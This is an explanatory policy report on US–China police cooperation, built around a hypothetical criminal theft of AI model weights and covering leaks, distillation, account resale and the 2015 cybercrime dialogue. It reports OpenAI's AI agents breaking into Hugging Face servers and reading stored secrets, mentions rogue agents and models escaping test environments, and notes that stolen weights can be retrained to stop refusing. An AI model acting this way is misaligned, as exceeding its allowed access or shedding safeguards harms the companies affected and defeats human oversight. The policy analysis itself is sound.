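# US–China police cooperation on cybercrime and the criminal theft of AI model weights

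## What criminal theft of model weights is and how two police forces cooperate

The United States and China have tried since 2015 to work together against cybercrime. Their ministers held talks that later lapsed, an agreement on legal assistance has been in place since the early 2000s, and contacts between the two police forces grew closer again in 2026. The theft of the most capable AI models by people who want to sell them is a newer crime that may test these channels. How much American and Chinese police could do about such a theft depends on what the thieves take and what one police force can lawfully do for another.

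### Model weights

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives good answers, so they hold what the model has learned. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may have a trillion weights. They are stored in files, which a computer can copy like any others.

Whoever makes the files bears nearly all the expense. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs, along with the data collection and research behind the models. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan by which the numbers fit together, and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer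 the architecture from the weights, and the computing power is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

A developer that offers its model only over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. These controls run on the developer's own servers, so they don't work on a copy running on someone else's machine. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

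Nobody can recall stolen model weights. When police seize a disk with the weights on it, they remove one copy and usually can't tell how many remain, so they can't be sure they have undone the theft, as they would by recovering a stolen painting.

Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND thinks makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and block. This is the defenders' one advantage, and they mostly lose it once the files have been stolen.

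### Espionage, insiders, distillation and stolen accounts

Criminal model theft here means copying or reselling weights without permission, by people who act for gain and not on a state's orders. Several other things look similar but call for quite different responses.

A state's spies might take the same files by the same technical route. The distinction matters for police cooperation because a government may well agree to arrest a thief who works for money, but it won't arrest its own intelligence officers at a rival's request. Investigators see the break-in first and learn who paid for it much later, if at all. A criminal may also sell the files to an intelligence service, whose purchase is espionage even though the theft was criminal.

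An employee who leaves for a rival firm usually takes know-how rather than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems as spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. That makes know-how harder to guard than weights, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. Insiders can also copy weights. But when an employee defects, the company typically knows who the suspect is and can guess where the secrets went, so a lawsuit against the new employer may do more than a police search.

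Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It copies the original model's abilities but not its weights, and it only requires asking the original many questions. American agencies accused six China-based AI firms of distillation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The trade in access to models is also large, and it is easy to mistake for a trade in the models themselves. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that underground markets sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. 龙's article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, reported the interview in Chinese. Some sellers promise a replacement if the AI company bans the first account. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount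 AI tokens on underground forums* describes one shop, Poison Claude, which pools accounts that hold free introductory credit and charges 5–15% of the official price, payable in cryptocurrency. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, summarising Matt Lenhard's investigation of these resellers, thought the business was mostly Chinese (Willison 2026). All these customers are using a model that still runs under the control of its developer or a cloud company, so either can cut them off, whereas nobody can cut off a person who holds the weights.

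### Leaks and thefts on record

As of December 2026, there is no public record of criminals selling the stolen weights of a frontier model. Some model weights have leaked, and thieves have taken other things from AI companies.

RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which a model among the best of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared in early 2023 with researchers who applied for it. The Verge reported that someone posted it on the message board 4chan a week after Meta began taking requests. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral AI, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. LLaMA's leaker gave the model away, so the case is evidence of how weights leak but offers little evidence about a market for them. It also supports the point about recall, because Meta could not get the model back.

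The closest case to a criminal sale of model weights came in May 2026, when Mistral was again the victim. A hacking group called TeamPCP advertised about 450 of the company's code repositories, totaling about five gigabytes, for $25,000 or the nearest offer. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and said it would publish everything for free if nobody paid within a week. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes the files as source code for training and running models. Mistral replied that the intruders had not accessed its core repositories, hosted services or research environments. In a security advisory, Mistral (2026) traced its part in the wider attack to a single developer's device.

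The five-gigabyte haul was too small to contain the weights of a frontier model. At one byte per weight, it could hold five billion weights, a small fraction of what such a model needs. But a sale of weights might take the same form as this sale, with an auction, a negotiable price and a deadline backed by a threat.

Other incidents of 2026 stopped short of weights or aimed at something else:

- In April outsiders reportedly got into Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was located. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, calls this a leak, but the outsiders gained use of the model and not, so far as anyone has reported, a copy of it.
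- In July a group known as JADEPUFFER turned to destroying companies' AI models instead of their ordinary data, at a cost to the victims of up to $500,000 for recovery, according to Antipov (2026), in *Месяцы обучения — и $500000 на восстановление*. These criminals had noticed what weights are worth to their owner. They did not need a buyer.
- Over the summer OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for thousands of developers. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and they also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's internal systems, as told in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No human thief was involved, but passwords and keys of this sort are what a thief would look for on the way to the weights.

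The lack of recorded thefts may not mean that none have happened. KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster, pointed out that no law in force requires AI companies to tell the public when a model escapes its test environment, so the silence of most developers proves little. The same caution seems right for stolen weights. A laboratory that lost a model but no customers' data might prefer to tell only the authorities. A buyer who paid for a stolen model would also have strong reasons to keep quiet.

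### The four forms of cooperation

TeamPCP is also a good example of what police can do across a border when their countries are on good terms. Australian police and the FBI received tip-offs about the group in April 2026. On 26 August, officers searched properties in and around Perth and arrested two men, roughly four months after the investigations began, according to the Australian Computer Society. They seized electronic devices and charged the men with 14 offences between them (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Both men are only accused so far.

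Much of this cooperation is informal contact between police officers, which involves no court and needs no treaty. One officer tells another what name a suspect uses online, or asks who rents a certain server. The FBI posts agents called legal attachés to embassies to maintain these contacts. At the press conference in Perth, the Australian commander introduced an acting FBI legal attaché, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). Through informal contact, officers can share names, leads and warnings and agree on a common date for raids, sometimes within hours. However, courts often won't accept the information as evidence, and either side can stop answering without giving a reason.

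Companies routinely delete their logs, often within weeks, so investigators use urgent preservation requests to have a copy saved immediately. American law requires a provider to keep records for 90 days when the authorities ask, and this period can be extended once for another 90 days. A request only preserves the records. Investigators still need a legal way to obtain the contents, which can be settled later.

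That route is usually mutual legal assistance, a formal request by one state for another to gather evidence for a criminal case. A designated office in one state sends the request in writing to its counterpart in the other. The receiving state then uses its own powers to search a flat, order a bank to produce records or question a witness, and sends back the results in a form that can be used at trial. It is the only one of the four that reliably yields evidence obtained by compulsion, but it is slow. The United States and China make these requests under the Mutual Legal Assistance Agreement of 2000, or MLAA.

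The last form of cooperation is the surrender of a suspect. Extradition does this formally, under a treaty or a law, but the United States and China have no extradition treaty, and China's extradition law forbids the surrender of Chinese citizens. A suspect can still be arrested without a treaty, because a state can deport a foreigner who has broken its immigration rules or prosecute the suspect itself with evidence from abroad. Australia is itself prosecuting the two men in Perth, after an investigation it shared with the FBI.

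| Form of cooperation | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Informal police contact | FBI, including its legal attachés | Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry |
| Urgent preservation of data | FBI and the Justice Department's computer crime section | Ministry of Public Security |
| Mutual legal assistance | Justice Department, Office of International Affairs | Ministry of Justice, which passes requests to police, prosecutors or courts |
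| Surrender of suspects | Justice Department and State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the courts for extradition; Ministry of Public Security for deportation |

The formal procedures are often subject to dual criminality, which means a state may refuse help unless the conduct is also a crime under its own law. The two countries' offences normally have to cover the same conduct but don't need the same name. A country with no statute on AI models may still punish breaking into a computer, and that could be enough. States insist on dual criminality most firmly for extradition and for intrusive steps such as searches. Police can share information without it, though they seldom put much effort into cases where the conduct is legal at home.

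### A hypothetical theft

Suppose a criminal group with no state sponsor breaks into an American AI laboratory and copies an unreleased model. A broker in China offers copies for cryptocurrency. One buyer runs a copy on rented servers in a third country.

Copying the weights can take only a few hours. A trillion weights at one byte each make one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the laboratory stores each weight in two bytes, the transfer takes about 4.4 hours. Each further copy, from the group to the broker or from the broker to a buyer, takes about as long on a similar line.

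Little in this story is new except the goods themselves. Thieves and sellers are often different people. Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* that TeamPCP has a leader, but security experts see it less as one group than as people from several gangs who sometimes work together. A close associate of TeamPCP sells data from other companies' breaches on criminal forums. TeamPCP also attacked LiteLLM, a tool that connects users to AI models, and stole keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, including many leading technology companies.

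Whether the crime would be profitable is less clear. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could not make money by offering a stolen model to the public as an online service, since even a state such as Russia lacks the hardware to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that the public cannot otherwise get and that performs unusually well for its price. An unreleased model may fit that exception, and the imagined broker sells copies, so the buyers bear the running costs. Buyers' distrust is probably the bigger obstacle. Experts told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that darknet sellers already pass off ordinary, safe models as special hacking AI and overcharge for them (*В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, 2026). Buyers would therefore want proof that the broker's files were real, and so would the police,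 who could not be sure from an advertisement alone that a theft had taken place.

Investigators would first need server logs, preserved before anyone deletes them. The Americans have the laboratory's logs, but those of the rented servers are in the third country, and the records of the broker's internet connection are in China. Investigators would also need to identify the broker, perhaps from a payment trail, an account registration or a careless message. Chinese police are far better placed to do this than the FBI. Investigators would want to seize the copies that the broker and the buyer hold, both to take them out of circulation and to compare them with the original. They would also need an arrest, which only the Chinese authorities can make inside China.

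The order matters because a public arrest warns everyone else who has a copy. Speed matters too. The Perth arrests took two close allies about four months, but TeamPCP gave its buyers only a week before it would publish Mistral's files. If the broker set the same deadline and kept to it, police would have seven days to find the copies before anyone with enough disk space could download one.

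## The main views on whether police cooperation could work

Officials and scholars disagree about whether Chinese police would help find the broker in those seven days. Some expect them to help, because criminals with powerful models threaten China too. Others think Beijing would help only when relations were good or when it got enough in return. Sceptics in Washington would rather not ask for help, and a smaller group thinks only a treaty would make cooperation last.

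Hardly any of the people who hold these views are thinking of criminal model theft, so their arguments apply only partly to stolen weights. Police officials talk about drugs, fraud and fugitives. Most of those who discuss AI are thinking of criminals misusing a model, which they can often do through an ordinary account.

### Shared interest

Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, makes the most ambitious case that the two countries need each other. He co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and has sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). The columnist Thomas Friedman set out Mundie's argument in The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026). For years the two governments have planted malicious software in each other's networks, but each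 knew that if it shut down the other's power grid, it would lose its own. A small criminal group has no grid to lose, so once AI lets such a group attack a country's infrastructure, the threat of retaliation protects neither state. Both therefore have reason to keep the models out of criminals' hands.

Mundie concludes that the United States and China must lead in controlling the distribution of these models and in building defences in case they "leak out". That could include theft, though Mundie was discussing cyberdefence, not police. By September 2026, Mundie had more specifically proposed real-time monitoring of AI agents under a joint framework, according to *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* (Stan, 2026). This would probably be less effective against thieves, because the AI companies could not monitor a stolen copy.

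Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closer to the subject than any other American official. After the two presidents met in May 2026, he said the countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Best practices would help laboratories prevent a theft but would not help anyone catch the thief. Bessent also doubted that the talks would be happening if China led in AI, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder). In September, President Xi Jinping said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, quoted in *Xi tells Trump the US and China can jointly prevent AI misuse* (Stan, 2026).

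FBI Director Kash Patel defends cooperation by pointing to results. In an interview for *Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (Winter, 2026), he accepted that China would go on acting as an adversary, but said that "if we can go and have wins for America, then we must engage". The FBI and the Ministry of Public Security now have working groups on cyber fraud, violent crimes against children, drugs and fugitives, and their officers visit each other in alternate months. Patel calls law enforcement "an apolitical mission". Fraud suits this argument because it has victims in both countries. In a statement on Patel's talks in Beijing, the FBI said that the same scammers have stolen billions from Chinese and Americans alike (The Washington Times, 2025).

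Patel's Chinese counterparts say much the same. Wang Xiaohong, the Minister of Public Security, called for deeper "practical cooperation" against a range of crimes when he met Patel in July, according to Reuters' *China’s top police chief and FBI director vow closer law enforcement cooperation* (2026). The ministry describes joint work against drugs as "institutionalized" (China Daily, 2026), which implies that it is a routine rather than a favour. The state news agency Xinhua argues in a commentary, *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation serves public interests, promotes stable ties* (2026), that the lack of an extradition treaty and the differences between the two legal systems should not stop the police from working together.

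None of the four working groups covers AI or trade secrets. Patel says the FBI shares information only on the four types of crime the groups cover, and that China does the same in return. A request about stolen weights would need a new group or a broad reading of "cyber fraud".

Scholars who take part in a long-running unofficial dialogue between the two countries have applied the argument to AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposes that when people try to misuse AI models, the governments tell each other what those people did, what they probably wanted and who they might be, which is close to ordinary police work. Qi Haotian, replying from the Chinese side, says poor cross-border law enforcement is one of the things that make AI misuse dangerous. Qi recommends small, well-defined projects, because officials who have worked together repeatedly learn to trust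 the procedure even if their governments remain rivals. Teng, an expert interviewed by China Daily, would also limit cooperation to shared risks such as AI-enabled cybercrime, and calls it "responsible self-protection". Cooperation may not need trust at the start, since Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the unofficial dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

The case for cooperation is stronger for misuse than for theft. When an American model is stolen, the victim is an American company, and a Chinese buyer may gain a model that it could not get legally. China also has less to gain than the United States from receiving the same help in return. Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and a thief has little reason to steal what anyone can download. China's interest in helping would depend mainly on what criminals might do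 with the stolen model, such as attack Chinese banks. Chinese officials would have to weigh that risk against the model's value to China.

### Cooperation as a bargain

Another reading of the same record is that Chinese police can help, but people well above them decide whether they do. Patel describes an apolitical mission, while Xinhua presents the recent cooperation as a concrete step towards the stable relationship that the two presidents agreed to build. A government that uses police cooperation to improve relations can also withhold it when relations get worse. China did so after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

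Unlike its rivals, this view explains both the joint raids and the periods when cooperation stopped. China's decision to stop cooperating over a visit to Taiwan is hard to explain if shared interest is enough, because the visit did nothing to reduce the crime. China also would not be sending officers to work with the FBI if it were simply hostile.

Few people say they hold this view, but it fits the terms that Chinese officials set. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Patel's interview by offering to cooperate in a spirit of "equality, respect and mutual benefit", according to Xinhua's *China open to enhancing dialogue with U.S. law enforcement authorities* (2026). The earlier Xinhua commentary suggests what the benefit might be. In it, Xinhua complains that the United States refused to return Guo Wengui, a fugitive whom China wanted for fraud, and that Guo then swindled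 Americans out of more than a billion dollars.

Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026), in *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, give the view a scholarly basis. They count more than 200 international agreements on policing and security since 2006 and argue that the Ministry of Public Security has used them to advance China's own vision of security. They cover the ministry's work worldwide and do not discuss stolen AI models.

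Politics shapes the American side too. Winter attributes the FBI's new partnerships partly to President Trump's personal approach to Xi, which a later president may not share. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more guarded than Patel and called cooperation on the chemicals used to make fentanyl "a work in progress".

AI gives both governments more to bargain over. Before the September summit, Beijing reportedly wanted to reopen discussion of the American export controls that keep China from buying advanced chips. Washington wanted to discuss Chinese companies' distillation of American models, according to Chen. A request for help with stolen weights would come amid these disputes, and a Chinese official might well ask why China should search for a copied American model while Washington accuses Chinese firms of copying and blocks their access to advanced chips. Negotiating a response could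 easily take more than a week.

People who accept that cooperation requires concessions still disagree about whether to make them. China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends that the United States make deeper engagement depend on measurable changes in what China does in cyberspace. MacCarthy and Schonander reject trades of this kind, such as better chips in return for limits on Chinese open-source models, and want the AI talks to be an exchange of technical knowledge without concessions. Catherine Thorbecke, in a column carried by Jewish World Review, also thinks that existential risks must not become bargaining chips, and adds that Chinese officials fear AI safety could become another excuse for restricting their country. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly told Chen in May that China probably hopes the United States will distinguish AI governance from technological containment.

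### Self-reliance

Jeff Crocker, an FBI supervisor who retired in 2024, told Winter that "China and Russia are our enemies, period." He worries that Chinese officers who visit FBI buildings to discuss fraud can use the partnership as "great cover" for espionage, learning who works there and looking for ways in. Patel replies that the FBI vets its visitors and takes countermeasures against spying.

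Others go further and argue that some of the criminals also work for the Chinese state. In July 2020 John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said that China gave cybercriminals a safe haven in exchange for their being "on call" to work for the state. If Demers was right, a request for help may reach officials who employ the suspect. Crocker and Demers were speaking about espionage and cybercrime in general.

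Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, expressed the same distrust about AI, telling Semafor that China might not be a trustworthy partner and that a dialogue on AI would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Earlier talks give this view some support. An analyst in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used the Biden-era AI meetings mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats who knew little about the technology.

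The case for self-reliance is stronger for model weights than for drugs or fraud, for a reason these critics do not give. To ask for help, the FBI would have to tell Chinese police what the thieves took and how to recognise it. If the police then raided the broker and seized the weights, the Chinese state would have an American frontier model. Police can burn seized drugs in front of witnesses, but if they deleted the files that way, nobody could be sure they had not made a copy first. A successful raid might therefore harm the United States more than a failed one. The best reply is that the broker is already in China, where the state could take or buy the files as soon as it heard of them. That reply is weaker if Beijing would not have heard of them without the FBI's request.

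Crocker and Blumenthal say more about what to avoid than about what to do instead. The usual alternatives are indictments, arrests when suspects travel, sanctions and better security at the laboratories. These appeal to sceptics because none requires Beijing's consent. Police in friendly countries can still help, as Australian officers did with TeamPCP. Better security can also prevent theft, which matters because nobody can recall stolen weights. Trump's slogan before the September summit, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", fits this approach, though he was arguing against new restrictions on AI, not against working with China.

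The United States can rely on itself and still talk to China. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that McGuire thinks these controls would not rule out cooperation with China on AI safety.

### A treaty

Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, thinks the two countries cannot solve the problem alone. AI is cheap, widely sold and easy to copy, so criminals will go wherever the rules are weakest. Zheng looks to the nuclear non-proliferation system, which relies on tight control of materials, a duty on each state to police its own companies and citizens, and a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. The control of materials does not transfer well to AI, because laptops and accounts are much easier to get than enriched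 uranium. Zheng would start with agreement between Washington and Beijing on the worst uses of AI, extend it to other countries and work through the United Nations.

Zheng also gives a reason to distrust arrangements that depend on goodwill. The official AI talks in Geneva in 2024 led to nothing substantial, partly because the US administration changed.

Other supporters of common rules have different rules in mind:

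- Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, points out that two recent incidents with rogue AI agents involved OpenAI's systems and no Chinese company, so the danger does not come only from the rival.
- Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he supports talks with China so that there is "some kind of international agreement" on the limits of AI.
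- Chris Lehane of OpenAI would support a global body that the United States leads and China joins, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).
- Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants the two governments to define red lines on several subjects, among them "model theft". This is the most direct reference to the crime, but Triolo has in mind an understanding between two governments for managing crises, not a treaty.

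These proposals concern the governance of AI. A treaty on criminal law would require less of states. They would agree on which acts are crimes, how quickly to preserve data and how to answer requests for evidence. The Budapest Convention of 2001 has such rules, but China has not joined it, and the UN Convention of 2024 is not yet in force. A treaty is attractive because it gives officials who receive a request a duty and a procedure to follow, whatever the state of relations between the two countries. A government that refused a request would have to give a reason that the treaty allows.

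Treaties on AI have many opponents, but their objections have much less force against a duty to help catch people who break into computers. They object to regulating AI or to agreeing on everything at once. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the bilateral talks to aim even for shared norms. A Tsinghua University scholar cited in the newsletter AI Safety in China considers a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and prefers narrow areas where their interests overlap.

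Chen reported that some analysts propose a compromise, a pledge to reduce malicious activity that uses AI, modeled on the 2015 cybersecurity agreement. Such a pledge would be quicker to make and easier to abandon than a treaty.

### Where the views part

The four positions overlap in practice. Zheng wants bilateral talks as well as a UN framework, and Patel works with Chinese police while guarding against their spies. But the positions depend on different answers to nine questions.

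| Question | Shared interest | Bargain | Self-reliance | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the 2015 cybercrime dialogue achieve, and why did it lapse? | It produced real results | It lapsed when relations soured | Chinese promises changed little | It lapsed because nothing bound either side |
| How did political disputes close and reopen the channel in 2022–2026? | Working contacts can survive disputes | The channel followed the diplomacy | It failed when Americans needed it | Formal duties held up better than goodwill |
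| Is stealing model weights a crime in both countries? | Yes | Yes | Yes in the United States, at least | Not clearly enough without common definitions |
| Could evidence cross the border in time? | Yes, if police talk directly | Yes, when Beijing wants it to | No, but evidence from elsewhere can be enough | Only under agreed procedures |
| What would the Budapest and UN conventions add? | Useful detail, but nothing essential | Little, since politics would still decide | Little, since China would not honour them | Duties that hold when relations are bad |
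| What does China's campaign against scam compounds show? | China acts against criminals who harm both countries | China acts when it gains something | China acts mainly for Chinese victims | Joint campaigns fade without common rules |
| How does China police AI crime and trade-secret theft at home? | Seriously, even for foreign victims | Capably but selectively | Leniently when the victim is foreign | Under laws close enough to others' for common rules |
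| What does China ask in return? | Little more than similar help | A price that the United States can pay | A price that it should refuse | Requests that fixed rules can settle |
| What do US indictments achieve without Chinese help? | Too little to replace Chinese police | Too little, though they may add leverage | Arrests abroad and some deterrence | Too little while suspects stay at home |

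## What the 2015 cybercrime dialogue achieved and why it lapsed

The United States and China once set up many of the arrangements that a request about the broker would need. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that each country would help the other investigate cybercrime, and over the next two years their ministers agreed on guidelines, contact points and a hotline. The agreement became famous because Chinese hacking of American companies fell steeply around the same time. That fall is mainly evidence of how Beijing managed its own hackers, and there is far less evidence that Chinese police helped American police.

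### The promises of September 2015

The agreement followed a threat of sanctions. Official talks on cybersecurity had stopped in May 2014, when China suspended a joint working group over the US indictment of five Chinese army officers for hacking. In June 2015 Americans learned that hackers had taken the records of some 22 million current and former federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). By that summer the press was reporting that Obama might impose sanctions on Chinese state companies and senior officials, according to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, a top Communist Party official, to negotiate. About a week before Xi arrived, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese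 President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Two of the promises in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) bear on stolen models. First, each country would respond in good time to the other's requests for information or help about malicious cyber activity, including requests to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and stop attacks coming from its own territory. Each would also report back on its investigations "as appropriate". Second, neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for the commercial benefit of companies.

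The presidents also created the High-Level Joint Dialogue, in which ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests. Officials could use a hotline to raise stalled requests with someone more senior. Attorney General Loretta Lynch and Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson, the American co-chairs, welcomed these steps but warned that Chinese "words must be matched by actions" (Lynch and Johnson, in *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*).

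The promise about trade secrets drew nearly all the attention. But if a gang with no state sponsor stole a model, neither government would have broken that promise, and the FBI would have to rely on the looser promise to answer requests. That promise set no deadline, applied only as far as each country's laws allowed, and let a government refuse a request without explaining why. The cyber provisions also did not mention arresting anyone or returning stolen files.

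The promise about trade secrets also had gaps. It did not cover spying for national security, and CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* counted the theft of the personnel records as such spying. Segal and Laskai add that a government could claim a security motive for hacking defence contractors or firms whose products have both civilian and military uses. Frontier models have both kinds of use. If a Chinese agency paid the thieves for stolen weights, it might well break the promise by giving the weights to a Chinese AI company, but probably not by giving them to the army.

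### Three rounds of talks

Lynch and Johnson first met Guo Shengkun, then Minister of Public Security, in Washington on 1 December 2015. They adopted guidelines on what a request for help should contain and how soon the other side should respond, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The published summary gives no time limits. The ministers also reviewed progress on cases the two sides had selected in September, and named theft of trade secrets among the crimes their investigators would work on together. In April 2016 officials held a tabletop exercise, talking through hypothetical attacks to learn who on the other side had the authority to do what.

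The second round, held in Beijing in June 2016, came closest to addressing the theft of model weights. Both governments agreed to prioritize fighting hacking that steals intellectual property for commercial gain, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016). The Ministry of Public Security announced the same priority in China, according to Zhang's *China, US take aim at cybercrime* (2016). Officials agreed on procedures for the hotline and planned a workshop on handling requests under the MLAA. They also discussed an international network of 24-hour contact points that police can use to get urgent help with electronic evidence, but announced no decision.

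The practical work moved slowly. Suzanne Spaulding, an undersecretary at Homeland Security, led the American side in place of Lynch and Johnson, who had stayed home after the mass shooting in Orlando. Nine months after the presidents' agreement, she told reporters she was "very pleased to have temporary email addresses" for exchanging information, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016).

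By the third round, in Washington on 7 December 2016, the hotline was running. The ministers also agreed to continue a "Status Report on U.S./China Cybercrime Cases", which officials used to judge how well they were cooperating on individual cases. But other commitments had become weaker. The dialogue would meet once a year instead of twice. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), investigators would concentrate on hacking and online fraud, and stolen intellectual property was no longer on the list of priority cases. The governments only repeated that they would not steal it themselves. A break-in at an AI laboratory would still have counted as hacking, but it would have had no priority over other hacking cases.

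Guo wanted the dialogue to be the two countries' main channel on cyber matters and offered to continue it with the next American administration, according to the Chinese account by Zhou (2016). Both sides proposed holding a fourth round in China in 2017.

### Requests, messages and arrests

*China, US improve cooperation in cybersecurity* (Chen, 2016), a China Daily report on the third round, gives one of the few figures for actual police work. Over the previous year, China had asked for American help in 10 cybercrime cases, and the United States had asked for Chinese help in nine. Nobody said how many requests produced evidence or an arrest, or how long the answers took. The small numbers might mean that officials chose their cases carefully, or that investigators did not think it worth asking.

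The e-mail link was much busier. Chinese participants in unofficial talks in January 2017 said that the two sides had used it to handle more than 2,000 incidents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017). Most concerned botnets (networks of hijacked computers), counterfeit websites and security flaws in sites. Technicians can usually deal with these by blocking an address or repairing a page, without finding out who was responsible. The link is good evidence that both countries would routinely pass technical warnings to each other, but finding the broker would take detective work that such incidents don't usually require.

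The ministers announced the hotline's launch and planned to review its use, but neither government appears to have published an example of a call that moved a criminal case forward. An unnamed Chinese official told China Daily that the hotline had helped to reduce miscalculation, which would help diplomats more than police investigators.

The best evidence of police action is a Washington Post report from October 2015 that China had arrested a handful of hackers in September, shortly before Xi's visit, at the request of the United States. American officials had given China a list of suspects and told it to "round them up", according to a source quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Chinese government complies with US request, arrests hackers*. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that American officials believed the hackers had stolen commercial secrets to sell or pass on to Chinese state-run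 companies. If they were right, the case resembles the imagined theft quite closely, because it involved stolen technology, customers in China and suspects whom only Chinese police could reach. Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* called the arrests significant because Beijing had taken action and not only made statements.

In December, Xinhua reported that the theft of the OPM records was a criminal case, not a state operation, and the Post reported that China had arrested hackers whom it connected to the theft. Like the arrests reported in October, these took place shortly before Xi's visit. Nextgov's *China has arrested alleged OPM hackers* (2015) treated them as the same arrests, although the October reports had concerned commercial secrets. *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible* (Poplin, 2015) reports that American officials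 could not confirm that the people in custody were guilty. Some officials suspected contractors of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, who might have acted on their own, knowing the ministry would want the data. None of the records had turned up on black markets, which is odd if the thieves were after money.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Experts question China's promise to curb cybercrime*, Martin Libicki of RAND said that a trial, a name or the date of an arrest would have settled the matter. The Obama administration was also waiting to see whether China would prosecute. Its officials told the Post they did not know whether Beijing had changed its approach or only wanted to avoid sanctions.

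Even if China arrested the right people, the dialogue didn't lead to the arrests, which came before the presidents announced their agreement and more than two months before the ministers first met. China had also detained a hacker for the Americans in December 2010, after a long investigation by the inspector general of NASA, the US space agency. Krebs on Security reports that the suspect had broken into seven NASA systems and that the Chinese authorities held him under administrative law, with no word on whether he stood trial. So Chinese police could act on an American request without a ministerial dialogue, at least when Washington pressed hard enough. No arrest on the public record clearly resulted from the three rounds of talks.

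### The fall in Chinese hacking

The agreement's reputation rests largely on figures from FireEye, an American security company. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers nearly three and a half years of activity by 72 groups that the company suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 "network compromises", cases in which a group successfully entered a victim's network from outside, 182 of them in the United States. Segal and Laskai read the monthly figures as a drop from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Grady Summers, FireEye's chief technology officer, gave a second measure in Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016). The company had been investigating about 35 cases of Chinese espionage a month for corporate clients before the agreement and took on between three and ten a month afterwards, a fall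 of at least 70 percent.

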